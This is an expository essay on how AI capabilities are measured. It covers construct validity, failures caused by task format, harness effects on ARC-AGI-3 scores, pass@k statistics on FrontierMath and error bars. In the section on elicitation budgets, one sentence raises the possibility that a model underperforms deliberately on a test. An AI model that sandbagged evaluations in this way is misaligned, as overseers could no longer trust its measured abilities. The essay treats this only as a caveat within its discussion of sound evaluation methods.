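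Psychologists deal with similar problems by giving people many tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also do well on others, the tests probably have something in common. Researchers have tried this on language models, but Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the method goes wrong because larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. The common factor in their scores is mostly size. Similarly, in a group of children aged from five to fifteen, scores for spelling, arithmetic and the long jump would all be closely related, mostly because of age rather than one general talent.

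Kearns's solution lets a model's size influence its abilities, and those abilities influence its test scores, with some allowance for measurement error. When fitted to results from a large public leaderboard, this approach no longer produced a dominant factor that merely tracked size. It also predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than an existing method based on model scaling. Prediction is a sensible criterion, because if a score for "mathematical reasoning" doesn't help to predict results on a new mathematics test, the label is wrong or the measurement is poor. But good predictions don't prove that the label is right, since a factor called "reasoning" might predict equally well under another name. The analysis also can't identify abilities that the leaderboard's tests never required.

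### Brittle success and unfamiliar methods

Fodor goes further and argues from the weaknesses of benchmarks that language models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks, because they learn superficial patterns rather than the structure of the problems. His evidence includes the arithmetic problems with irrelevant remarks, and studies in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice test changed scores by up to 25 percentage points. The most instructive example is an experiment in which BERT, after training, solved nearly all of a set of logic problems. When the researchers drew problems from the same range by a slightly different procedure, a difference no person would have noticed, its accuracy fell sharply, almost to chance on the harder problems.

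Grzankowski and colleagues lay out the reasoning behind arguments like this. A model with some ability should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is sufficient. If it fails at one of them, we should become less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such arguments can be informative. For example, a pupil who gets full marks from one teacher and does no better than chance with every other teacher has probably memorised the first teacher's questions.

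Some researchers think that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability, since something else may explain the failure better. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Language models made a similar mistake with an old riddle about a surgeon who refuses to operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son. The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models still gave it when the story was changed so that the mother was dead. In both cases, a question that sounds familiar prompts the familiar answer. We don't conclude from the Moses mistake that people can't understand questions, and the riddle alone is no better as evidence that models can't reason.

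This reply works for the riddle but not for the logic experiment. There, BERT's accuracy fell sharply across a set of ordinary problems, and the researchers identified the statistical patterns it had relied on. A single explanation that covers several failures is also more convincing than a separate excuse for each. Brittleness therefore counts more against an ability when the failures are widespread and when a known shortcut predicts them.

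Recent results in mathematics also count against Fodor's conclusion. Most of his evidence comes from models released between 2018 and 2024, and he saw strong reasons to doubt that reasoning models had overcome the problem. Since then, AI systems have proved and disproved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades, which superficial patterns that fail on new problems can't explain. His narrower claim, that a benchmark score isn't enough to establish a general ability, still holds. A model that proves theorems could be unreliable at something as different as reading a contract.

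A separate objection is that a model's method is unlike ours. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model's solution lacks generality merely because people would solve the problem differently. They argue that a method should be judged by whether it works on new cases. A general procedure for adding would count as competence at addition, however strange it looked, but a giant table of memorised sums would not.

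There are 8,100 ways to pair two two-digit numbers, so a model could easily memorise all the sums and succeed without a general method. There are about 81 quintillion pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no table could hold all their sums. Reliable success on randomly chosen ten-digit sums therefore shows that a system has some general method, even if we know nothing else about it. Harding and Sharadin add that a method which gives the right answer in every possible case should count as an ability, even if it is only a rule of thumb.

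The method does matter for some claims. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like ones, which also share people's uncertainties and mistakes. A model that replaces volunteers in a psychology experiment needs to be human-like. An engineer who wants the correct load on a bridge would be worse off with a system that reproduced human errors.

Unfamiliar methods also make it harder to predict where a system will fail. Fodor describes a study in which language models beat experts at predicting the results of neuroscience experiments. In a follow-up, models trained on neuroscience articles with every character in reverse order did about equally well. These models probably learned something different from the articles than a neuroscientist would. They may still predict well, but a neuroscientist's sense of which cases are easy would be a bad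 guide to when to trust them.

### Evidence from inside a model

Since different methods can produce the same answers, researchers sometimes look for the method in a network's internal computations. The clearest results come from small networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda and colleagues trained such a network on some of the possible sums. At first it memorised them and failed on the rest. Later it developed a circuit that converts the numbers into sines and cosines and combines them to get the answer. People don't learn to add hours this way, but the method works for every pair of numbers on the clock, including those the network has never seen.

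The researchers could also see the general circuit forming before the network did well on new sums. Millière and Rathkopf explain that the memorised answers interfered with the circuit for a while. Someone who knew only the scores would have dated the network's competence too late. In other cases, examining a network's internals could instead show that a perfect score came from a table of memorised answers.

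Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares an internal state to a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, but someone who uses it only to mop up spilled milk isn't navigating by it. For Yetman, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so makes the system's behaviour robust, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Researchers can test the last condition by intervening on the state. If they replace the state that seems to stand for 23 with the one for 24, and the model's answer to 23 + 34 changes from 57 to 58, the state is almost certainly part of how the model adds.

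The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is not a substitute for this kind of evidence. In one experiment that Fodor cites, researchers inserted a mistake early in a model's written reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, the model still gave the same answer more than 60% of the time, so that answer can't have depended much on the altered step.

For a large model, internal evidence is much harder to get. A researcher who finds an addition circuit has learned something definite about how the model adds, but "proving theorems" or "understanding other people" probably doesn't correspond to any single circuit. Failing to find a circuit is also only weak evidence that it isn't there, since the researcher may have looked in the wrong place or for a method too much like our own.

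## What a failure shows

Suppose someone multiplies 317 by 913 in their head and writes down 289,241. The correct product is 289,421, so this person may not know how to multiply, or may have multiplied correctly and then swapped two digits. A wrong answer is evidence against an ability only to the extent that someone with the ability would have been unlikely to give it.

A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if a model with the ability would often fail too. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that without it the model would fail a test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 5% (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95)). But if the answer format is so unfamiliar that a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, a failure lowers the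 probability only to about 39% (0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95)).

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means a missing competence. Animal researchers face this problem in the mirror test, in which an animal sees a mark on its own body in a mirror. An animal that leaves the mark alone may not recognise itself, or it may not mind the mark. For language models, Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three auxiliary factors that can cause a model to fail despite having the ability: task demands unrelated to the ability, limits on computation during the test, and interference between mechanisms inside the network.

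### Questions about grammar

There are two ways to test whether a language model can tell that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" isn't. The obvious way is to ask it which sentence is better English. The other way uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. Multiplying them gives the probability of a whole sentence:

*P*(sentence) = *P*(first token) × *P*(second token, given the first) × *P*(third token, given the first two) × …

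If a model assigns a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, it has picked up the difference. To answer a question about which sentence is grammatical, it must also interpret what the tester wants and report its choice in the right format, such as "1" or "2".

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with reading probabilities directly. They tested six models: three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models predicted the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items. In another, they chose the more plausible ending in 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The other two experiments used 735 pairs of grammatical and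 ungrammatical sentences. One asked about each sentence separately and the other about both together. Hu and Levy worded each question in three ways.

Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The less a question resembled ordinary word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a model that fails such questions doesn't necessarily lack the grammatical knowledge.

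Their conclusion applies to some earlier negative results. The 2024 survey *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a study in which Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical. The models did only somewhat better than chance, often changed their answers and tended to say yes. Other researchers then compared the probabilities that language models assigned to paired sentences from the same material, and the models were right nearly every time on most constructions. The exception was centre embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another and on which people also did little better than chance.

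Dentella and others object that this comparison is unfair, because nobody can read sentence probabilities out of a person's head. They add that people judge whether a sentence breaks a rule, not which of two sentences is more likely. The objection is a good reason not to say that models judge grammar as well as people do, but it is less of a problem for the narrower claim that models distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The questions a chatbot failed still matter to someone who wants it to proofread, because a proofreader has to point out mistakes.

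Extra demands may also affect weak models more than strong ones, much as young children can fail a test because they misunderstand the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared asking with reading probabilities on two tasks, word prediction and grammar. On two others they compared producing an answer with choosing one from a list. One of these tasks was to continue patterns of digits. The other consisted of trick questions, such as what a coat costs if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more. (The tempting answer is $3, and the right one is $1.50.)

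The harder format generally lowered scores, and on three of the four tasks smaller models' scores fell significantly more (*p* = 0.009 for digit patterns, 0.046 for grammar and 0.005 for word prediction). The trick questions were the exception, partly because the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, on digit patterns and word prediction, and both abilities showed up earlier in the easier format. An ability that seems to appear at a certain size or stage of training may therefore have been present earlier but hidden by the test's format.

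For the digit patterns, however, guessing could produce a similar result. Suppose a small model can solve 10% of some problems and a large one 90%. If each is given two options and guesses on the problems it can't solve, the small model's score rises from 10% to 55%, while the large model's rises only from 90% to 95%. The grammar results don't have this weakness, because both methods offered two options, but they only just reached statistical significance. The word prediction results are the most convincing of the three.

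### Nested sentences

A comparison between people and models can go wrong if only the people get help with the task. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They used sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red", in which "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". They checked whether the model gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the incorrect one.

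The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb, "holds". Lakretz and colleagues then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". When the three nouns were plural, singular and plural, as they are here, all four models preferred the incorrect "hold" more often than not. In an earlier experiment with Italian sentences, people also found the inner verb difficult, but they did better than chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fell short in processing nested structure.

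As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, whereas the models had seen only the test sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt to give the models a similar orientation, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The examples may have taught the models something besides what the task was. But practice and feedback may have taught the people something too, so the comparison is fairer with the examples than without them. A model also seems unlikely to learn English verb agreement from a handful of sentences. The examples more probably showed it which noun the verb had to agree with.

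### The dispute over letter strings

A failure is harder to interpret when people disagree about which skills belong to the ability. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees that "a b c d" changes to "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in language models.

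In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) suspected that the models relied on similar problems in their training data. They wrote new problems with alphabets in which 2 to 20 letters had changed places, and others with symbols instead of letters. Someone who understands the analogy should be able to solve these too. The researchers gave 136 people 14 problems each and excluded two who failed attention checks.

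| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 75.3% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% |

People did about equally well however many letters had moved, while the models did worse on shuffled alphabets and worse still on symbols. The models might have failed because they hadn't registered the new order, so Lewis and Mitchell had also asked them which letter came next in a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 had evidently registered the change, because it answered correctly at least 99% of the time.

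Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in reply, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that language models struggle with these problems because they are bad at counting items in a list, which they must do to find each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet. On their own set of shuffled problems, GPT-4 scored 21.7%, while a version that could write and run code did about as well as people. It used code only to find the letters' positions, without being told to. When the researchers told this version not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the versions.

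They also tested the supposed obstacle separately, by asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. It was right only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had trouble with positions. This result doesn't conflict with the earlier check, since a model may be able to find the next letter in a list without being able to measure distances.

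But measuring those distances may be part of drawing the analogy. Webb and colleagues treat it as preparation that supplies the inputs for analogical reasoning. Someone could reply that drawing an analogy means noticing that two pairs of letters are related in the same way, and that GPT-4 needed a program to find the relation. The best reason to side with Webb and colleagues is that people could look back at the alphabet on the screen, so the code made up for a difficulty that people hardly had.

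The evidence that GPT-4 matched people is also less precise than the evidence that code helped it. In an earlier version of their reply, under the same title, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) explain that they tested the code-running version on only 120 problems because they had to mark its answers by hand. The margin of error is therefore up to nine percentage points either way. They also made the model try again whenever it declined to answer.

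Counting doesn't explain every failure of this kind. In a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used grids of digits with one entry missing. Moving the gap from its usual place at the bottom right made the models much less accurate but didn't affect people's accuracy. On analogies between stories, the order of the possible answers influenced the models but not people. Neither change obviously requires more counting, so anyone who still thinks these models have a general ability to reason by analogy needs another explanation for these failures. However, people also did poorly on the more complex letter strings.

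All these results are now out of date. The studies used models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, mostly without letting them reason before they answered, and Lewis and Mitchell explicitly left models trained to reason for later work. AI systems have since done very well on the ARC puzzles, which also require the solver to infer a rule from examples. The old failures are no longer a reason to doubt that AI systems can infer rules this way, but they are still useful as examples of how people argue about failure.

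### Too little computation

A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer at once, all the work must fit into a single pass through the network, and theoretical results show that this isn't enough for many multi-step problems. Writing the steps down gives the model more passes and lets it read its earlier results. To multiply 317 by 913, for example, it could write that 317 × 900 is 285,300, 317 × 13 is 4,121, and the sum is 289,421. A student who can't do this in her head may manage it immediately with pen and paper.

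The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because the network always computes the same probabilities from the same text. He wrote that people can recover from a slip if they get more time, but that more time does not help a language model. That was a reasonable description of models that have to answer immediately. But developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 study in which more of this reasoning improved scores on difficult mathematics and science questions.

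A model can also use extra computation without writing out steps. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation any number of times before producing a word. In an example that Millière and Rathkopf reproduce, someone making small lamps by putting glow sticks into jars needs bigger jars, and the model has to fill in what was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. The question and the network stayed the same, so a tester who allowed only a few repetitions would have recorded a failure on a sentence the model could complete correctly.

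### Interference inside the network

Sometimes a network contains a mechanism that could solve a problem, but another mechanism interferes. The clearest case is the small network that learned to add on a clock face, where memorised answers hid the general method for a while. Millière and Rathkopf add that even a fully trained network can contain several circuits for the same sum. If one is general and another only approximate, the approximate one may shift the answer away from the correct value.

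Something similar may happen in large language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps were the same. Perhaps a tendency to produce likely text competed with the decoding. Models trained to reason do much better on such tasks, but their accuracy and the length of their reasoning still depend on how likely the answer is.

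Interference is the hardest of the three factors to confirm. A tester can reword a question or allow more time, but finding competing mechanisms usually requires looking inside the network, which is seldom possible for large models. Until someone finds them, interference is only one possible explanation for the failure. Van Duijn and colleagues themselves take the gap in the cipher experiment as a sign that GPT-4 didn't understand the task robustly.

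### One model in two harnesses

The harness can affect a score more than any of these question formats. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games from ARC-AGI-3, where the score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the history when it became too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

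| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

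A tester who had used only the standard harness at low effort would have reported a score of 17.5% for a model that can score 99.9%. In the standard harness, more effort mostly raised the score, although the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. With the adapter, effort made little difference to the score. The higher scores didn't require more computing either, since the adapter cost less to run at every effort level.

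The adapter contained no information about the games. It only kept or condensed what the model had already worked out, so the higher score reflects the model's own ability. It also made the test more like the one people took, because people don't forget their reasoning between moves. The standard harness is like making a player repeatedly forget everything except some notes. The lower scores under that harness still reveal a weakness, because the model didn't always write down what it would need later.

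According to ARC Prize, the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models from different companies using the same minimal software. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its own developer built for it. ARC Prize will report both results from now on, although it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. For a customer, the more relevant result is the one from software more like their own.

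### "It would succeed if asked properly"

After cases like these, someone can respond to any failure by saying that the model would have succeeded with a better prompt or harness. No number of failures can refute this, because there is always another prompt to try. The previous section defined a capability as reliable success under some set of conditions, and that definition has the same weakness if nobody limits the conditions.

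Linguists have argued about what people's errors show about their knowledge of grammar. If a theory attributes a grammatical rule to all speakers, its defenders can blame every counterexample on poor memory or inattention. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that such explanations need independent evidence, because otherwise they only protect the theory from counterexamples, and that researchers rarely provide this evidence even for people.

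Independent evidence means that the supposed obstacle should predict something besides the failure it explains. Webb and colleagues' reply does well by this standard. If counting was the obstacle, GPT-4 should have failed at measuring distances between letters, succeeded on the analogies when it could run code, and failed again when it couldn't. All three predictions were correct. The claim that the prompt must have been bad predicts nothing until someone says what was wrong with the prompt and tries a better one.

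A failure is stronger evidence that an ability is missing when other explanations for it have been tested and ruled out. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. People needed about six examples to learn one version of the task, but the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone argues that sharper eyesight couldn't explain people's success, because the images were simple, and that people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. He adds that even ducklings can learn to tell same from different. He concludes that networks with this design, which was common in the 2010s, lacked an efficient way to learn the relation. Someone might still find a test that these networks pass, but few other explanations for their failure remain.

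Testers can also fix an elicitation budget in advance, such as twenty prompts, a certain set of tools and $300 of computing per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom used that $300 limit in their test on open conjectures. A failure then supports the specific claim that the model didn't succeed within this budget, and anyone who thinks the budget was too small can repeat the test with a larger one. The claim doesn't cover every possible prompt. A model may also underperform deliberately, and a larger budget won't necessarily correct that.

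Trying many prompts can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model gets half of all questions right with any of twenty prompts, and the tester tries each prompt on a fresh set of 100 questions. By luck alone, the best prompt will score about 59% on average. The tester should try the winning prompt again on new questions before concluding that it revealed anything.

People and models should get equal help, as the dispute over nested sentences showed, but the help needn't be identical. Firestone points out that psychologists reward rats with water and children with stickers, because dollars would mean nothing to a rat. Similarly, code that finds the positions of letters may do for a model what a glance at the alphabet does for a person. Sometimes it is fairer to give people the machine's constraints. Image-recognition networks once seemed bizarre for labelling certain meaningless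 patterns as crossword puzzles or armadillos, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to do the same, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Help can also go so far that it does the task itself, as a calculator does in a test of multiplication. One way to check for this is to give the same help to someone who clearly lacks the ability. If they succeed too, success with that help isn't evidence of the ability. By this test, telling a model to write down its steps is legitimate, since it wouldn't help a model that can't multiply. A hint that contains the main idea of a proof gives too much help, at least if the claim is that the model can find proofs alone.

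Running code is a harder case. In a third harness that ARC Prize describes, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. The model designed these tools itself, which a weaker model might not have managed. But the people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools, so ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

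In July 2025, as AI companies were announcing their results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote on social media that a contest's format can greatly affect what its results mean. Each country sends up to six students, who work alone with pen and paper and have four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days. Tao imagined giving them several days instead, rewriting the problems more conveniently, allowing textbooks and the internet, or letting the six work together. Their team leader might give hints, submit only their best solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still write every solution, but some who wouldn't earn a bronze medal under the normal rules might reach the standard for gold. Tao therefore advised caution in comparing AI results with one another or with the students' results when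 the companies had chosen their own test conditions.

Of Tao's changes, extra time and clearer wording may reveal an ability that the normal rules hide, while hints may supply one that the students lack. Choosing the best solution raises the score even if no student has improved. If each of the six students has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, a leader who can recognise a correct proof will have one to submit about 74% of the time.

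## How many successes are enough

UNIFORM, the imaginary program that picks every token at random, would eventually get 317 × 913 right. If it chooses from 100,000 tokens and the answer is three tokens long, each attempt has a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of being right. At a million attempts per second, it would have about a 63% chance of writing 289,421 at least once in 32 years. It would be just as likely to write any particular wrong answer of the same length. Harding and Sharadin conclude that very few claims about what UNIFORM can do are true.

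One success in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts is clearly too few, but people and AI systems that can do something rarely succeed every time. How often they must succeed depends on what the success is for and whether anyone can tell a success from a failure.

### At least once and every time

Evaluators use two measures of repeated attempts. Pass@k extends the pass@8 formula for the eight FrontierMath teams to any number of independent attempts:

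pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed:

pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, the two measures soon move far apart:

| Attempts (*k*) | At least one success (pass@k) | All successes (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 17% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 3% |

A developer might report the last figure in the middle column and a critic might report the one beside it, even though both figures are for the same model.

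In practice nobody knows *p*, so evaluators estimate both measures from recorded runs. If a model succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the standard estimator is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only failures. For example, seven successes in ten runs give 45 possible pairs of runs. In three of these pairs both runs failed, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/45, or 93%. In 21 pairs both succeeded, so pass^2 is 21/45, or 47%. Putting 7/10 straight into the original formulas would give 91% and 49%. Those estimates are slightly off on average, because the formulas curve and so the errors from lucky and unlucky samples don't cancel out.

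For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate pass@k for each problem and average the results. Applying the formula to the model's average success rate instead would give a very different answer if the model does well on some problems and very badly on others.

### Thirty-two runs on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) shows how large the difference can be. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on 290 private problems from FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark it had also used for its human competition. Lucky guesses weren't a concern because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. The last column shows the results we would expect if GPT-5 had the same 29% chance of solving each problem.

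| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share | Share if every problem had a 29% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | Over 99.99% |

If GPT-5 had been equally likely to solve every problem, 32 runs would almost certainly have solved all 290. It solved fewer than half, so its successes were concentrated on a subset that it could solve fairly reliably. Two runs are enough to see this. The first run solved 85 problems and the second added only 16, so about 69 of the second run's 85 successes were repeats. GPT-5 therefore had roughly an 81% chance of solving a problem again after solving it once. Its pass^2, the chance of solving a problem in both of two runs, was about 24%, compared with 8% or 9% if every problem had been equally hard.

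Each time the number of GPT-5 runs doubled, the share of problems solved rose by about one percentage point less than it had with the previous doubling. The gain was 5.4 points from one run to two, but only 1.5 points from 16 runs to 32. Epoch AI guessed that the share would never reach 50%. Earlier evidence had suggested that each doubling adds about the same number of solved problems, in which case enough runs would solve nearly all of them.

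Epoch AI then pooled GPT-5's 32 runs with 95 runs from various other models. Together, the runs solved 165 problems, or 57%. Different models mostly solved the same problems, and GPT-5's runs solved only one that no other run did. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model did and was the only system that could search the web. Allowing for what further runs might add, Epoch AI estimated that all these models together could solve at most 70% of the problems, but it called this figure guesswork.

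Epoch AI had the answer key when it calculated the 46% and 57% figures, but someone who gave GPT-5 a new problem 32 times would get up to 32 different answers and might not know which was right. For that user, as Epoch AI says, the relevant figure is the single-run 29%. Epoch AI used the higher figures to anticipate later models' performance, reasoning that if a model can find the right ideas even once, a later model will probably find them reliably. The higher figures also help to interpret a later model's progress. If all its gains come from the 165 problems, it has become more reliable, whereas solving the others would suggest that it can do something new.

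### When the answer key is wrong

Some of the unsolved problems may have been impossible to get right because they contained errors. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems had errors, and in the October study it allowed for 10%. Subtracting that 10% and the 70% ceiling from the total leaves 20% of the problems that were likely out of reach for the models of the time.

The allowance was far too small. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

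Repeated runs can't distinguish a problem that is too hard from one with a wrong answer key, because the model records no successes either way. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers, which the October study had used. About 57% needed no change, which is also the share that models had solved. The match is probably partly a coincidence, since a model can give the expected answer to a problem with a minor error, but errors may well explain many of the apparent failures. The estimate that 20% of the benchmark was beyond the models no longer has much support.

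Newer models have since scored much higher on the corrected benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part, which means about one failure in 43 problems. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem. AI systems have now solved every problem in the tier at least once.

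### What zero successes can show

Epoch AI also picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. With the earlier runs, that made 132 attempts per problem, all of them failures. This doesn't prove that GPT-5's chance of solving them was zero. The method that gave lower limits for the museum's visitors gives an upper limit here. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail, equal to 5% puts the limit at approximately

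3 / *n*

For 132 attempts, this is about 2.3%. Epoch AI chose these problems because the first 32 attempts had failed, so it is safer to count only the 100 new attempts, which gives 3%.

Rates below that limit can still matter. Epoch AI imagines a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. GPT-5 would have a one in 1,024 chance of solving the whole problem on each attempt, and would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. Epoch AI would still describe that problem as within reach. If all ten of its chosen problems had been like this, there would have been about a 38% chance that none of the 1,000 new attempts succeeded.

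The 1,000 attempts don't show that GPT-5's success rate on unsolved problems in general was below 0.3%, the figure the formula would give, because they covered only ten of the 125 problems that no model had solved. If GPT-5 could have solved a quarter of the 125 within 100 attempts each, a random ten would still have included none of those about one time in twenty. To get a tighter limit on the share GPT-5 could solve, Epoch AI would have had to try more problems rather than make more attempts at the same ten.

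### How to calculate error bars

Successes raise the same difficulty. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. For *n* independent questions and a score of *p*, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the 95% margin is about twice that. A single run in which GPT-5 solves 29% of 290 problems therefore has a margin of about five percentage points either way.

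Thirty-two runs provide 9,280 attempts, but GPT-5 mostly solved the same problems each time, so they contain much less information about how it would do on other problems than 9,280 independent attempts would. The correct margin comes from averaging the 32 results for each problem and treating each average as one observation. Judging by how much the runs overlapped, it is about 4.5 points, hardly better than for a single run, whereas treating all the attempts as independent would give 0.9. The extra runs help more if the claim is only about these 290 problems. The margin then falls from about 2.7 points with one run to 0.5 with 32.

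Related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, cause a similar problem. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions, and found that this made the error more than three times as large on some popular benchmarks.

To compare two models, he recommends looking at their results question by question. Suppose one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 74. Each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the difference looks like noise when the scores are judged separately. But if the first model got right every question that the second did, plus six more, that is fairly good evidence that it is better, because if the models were equally able, all six disagreements would favour the same model only about 3% of the time. If they instead disagreed on 40 questions, with the first model right on 23 and the second on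 17, the same six-point lead would be very weak evidence.

Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that the resulting intervals are usually too narrow on small benchmarks. For example, in October 2026 the best system in First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, solved nine of ten problems. Miller's formula gives a range of 71% to 109%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%, and for ten out of ten it would give no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval, a common alternative for small samples, gives 60% to 98%. For GPT-6 Astra on its own, which solved seven, it gives 40% to 89%. Ten problems are too few to say much about how either system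 would do on other research problems.

### Time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long people need to complete it, and reports the length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first used it on 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, while one of the longer ones, rewriting a program for testing financial trades so that it runs 30 times as fast, takes eight hours.

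For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the work. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their times, counting only the attempts that succeeded. METR then runs an AI system on every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

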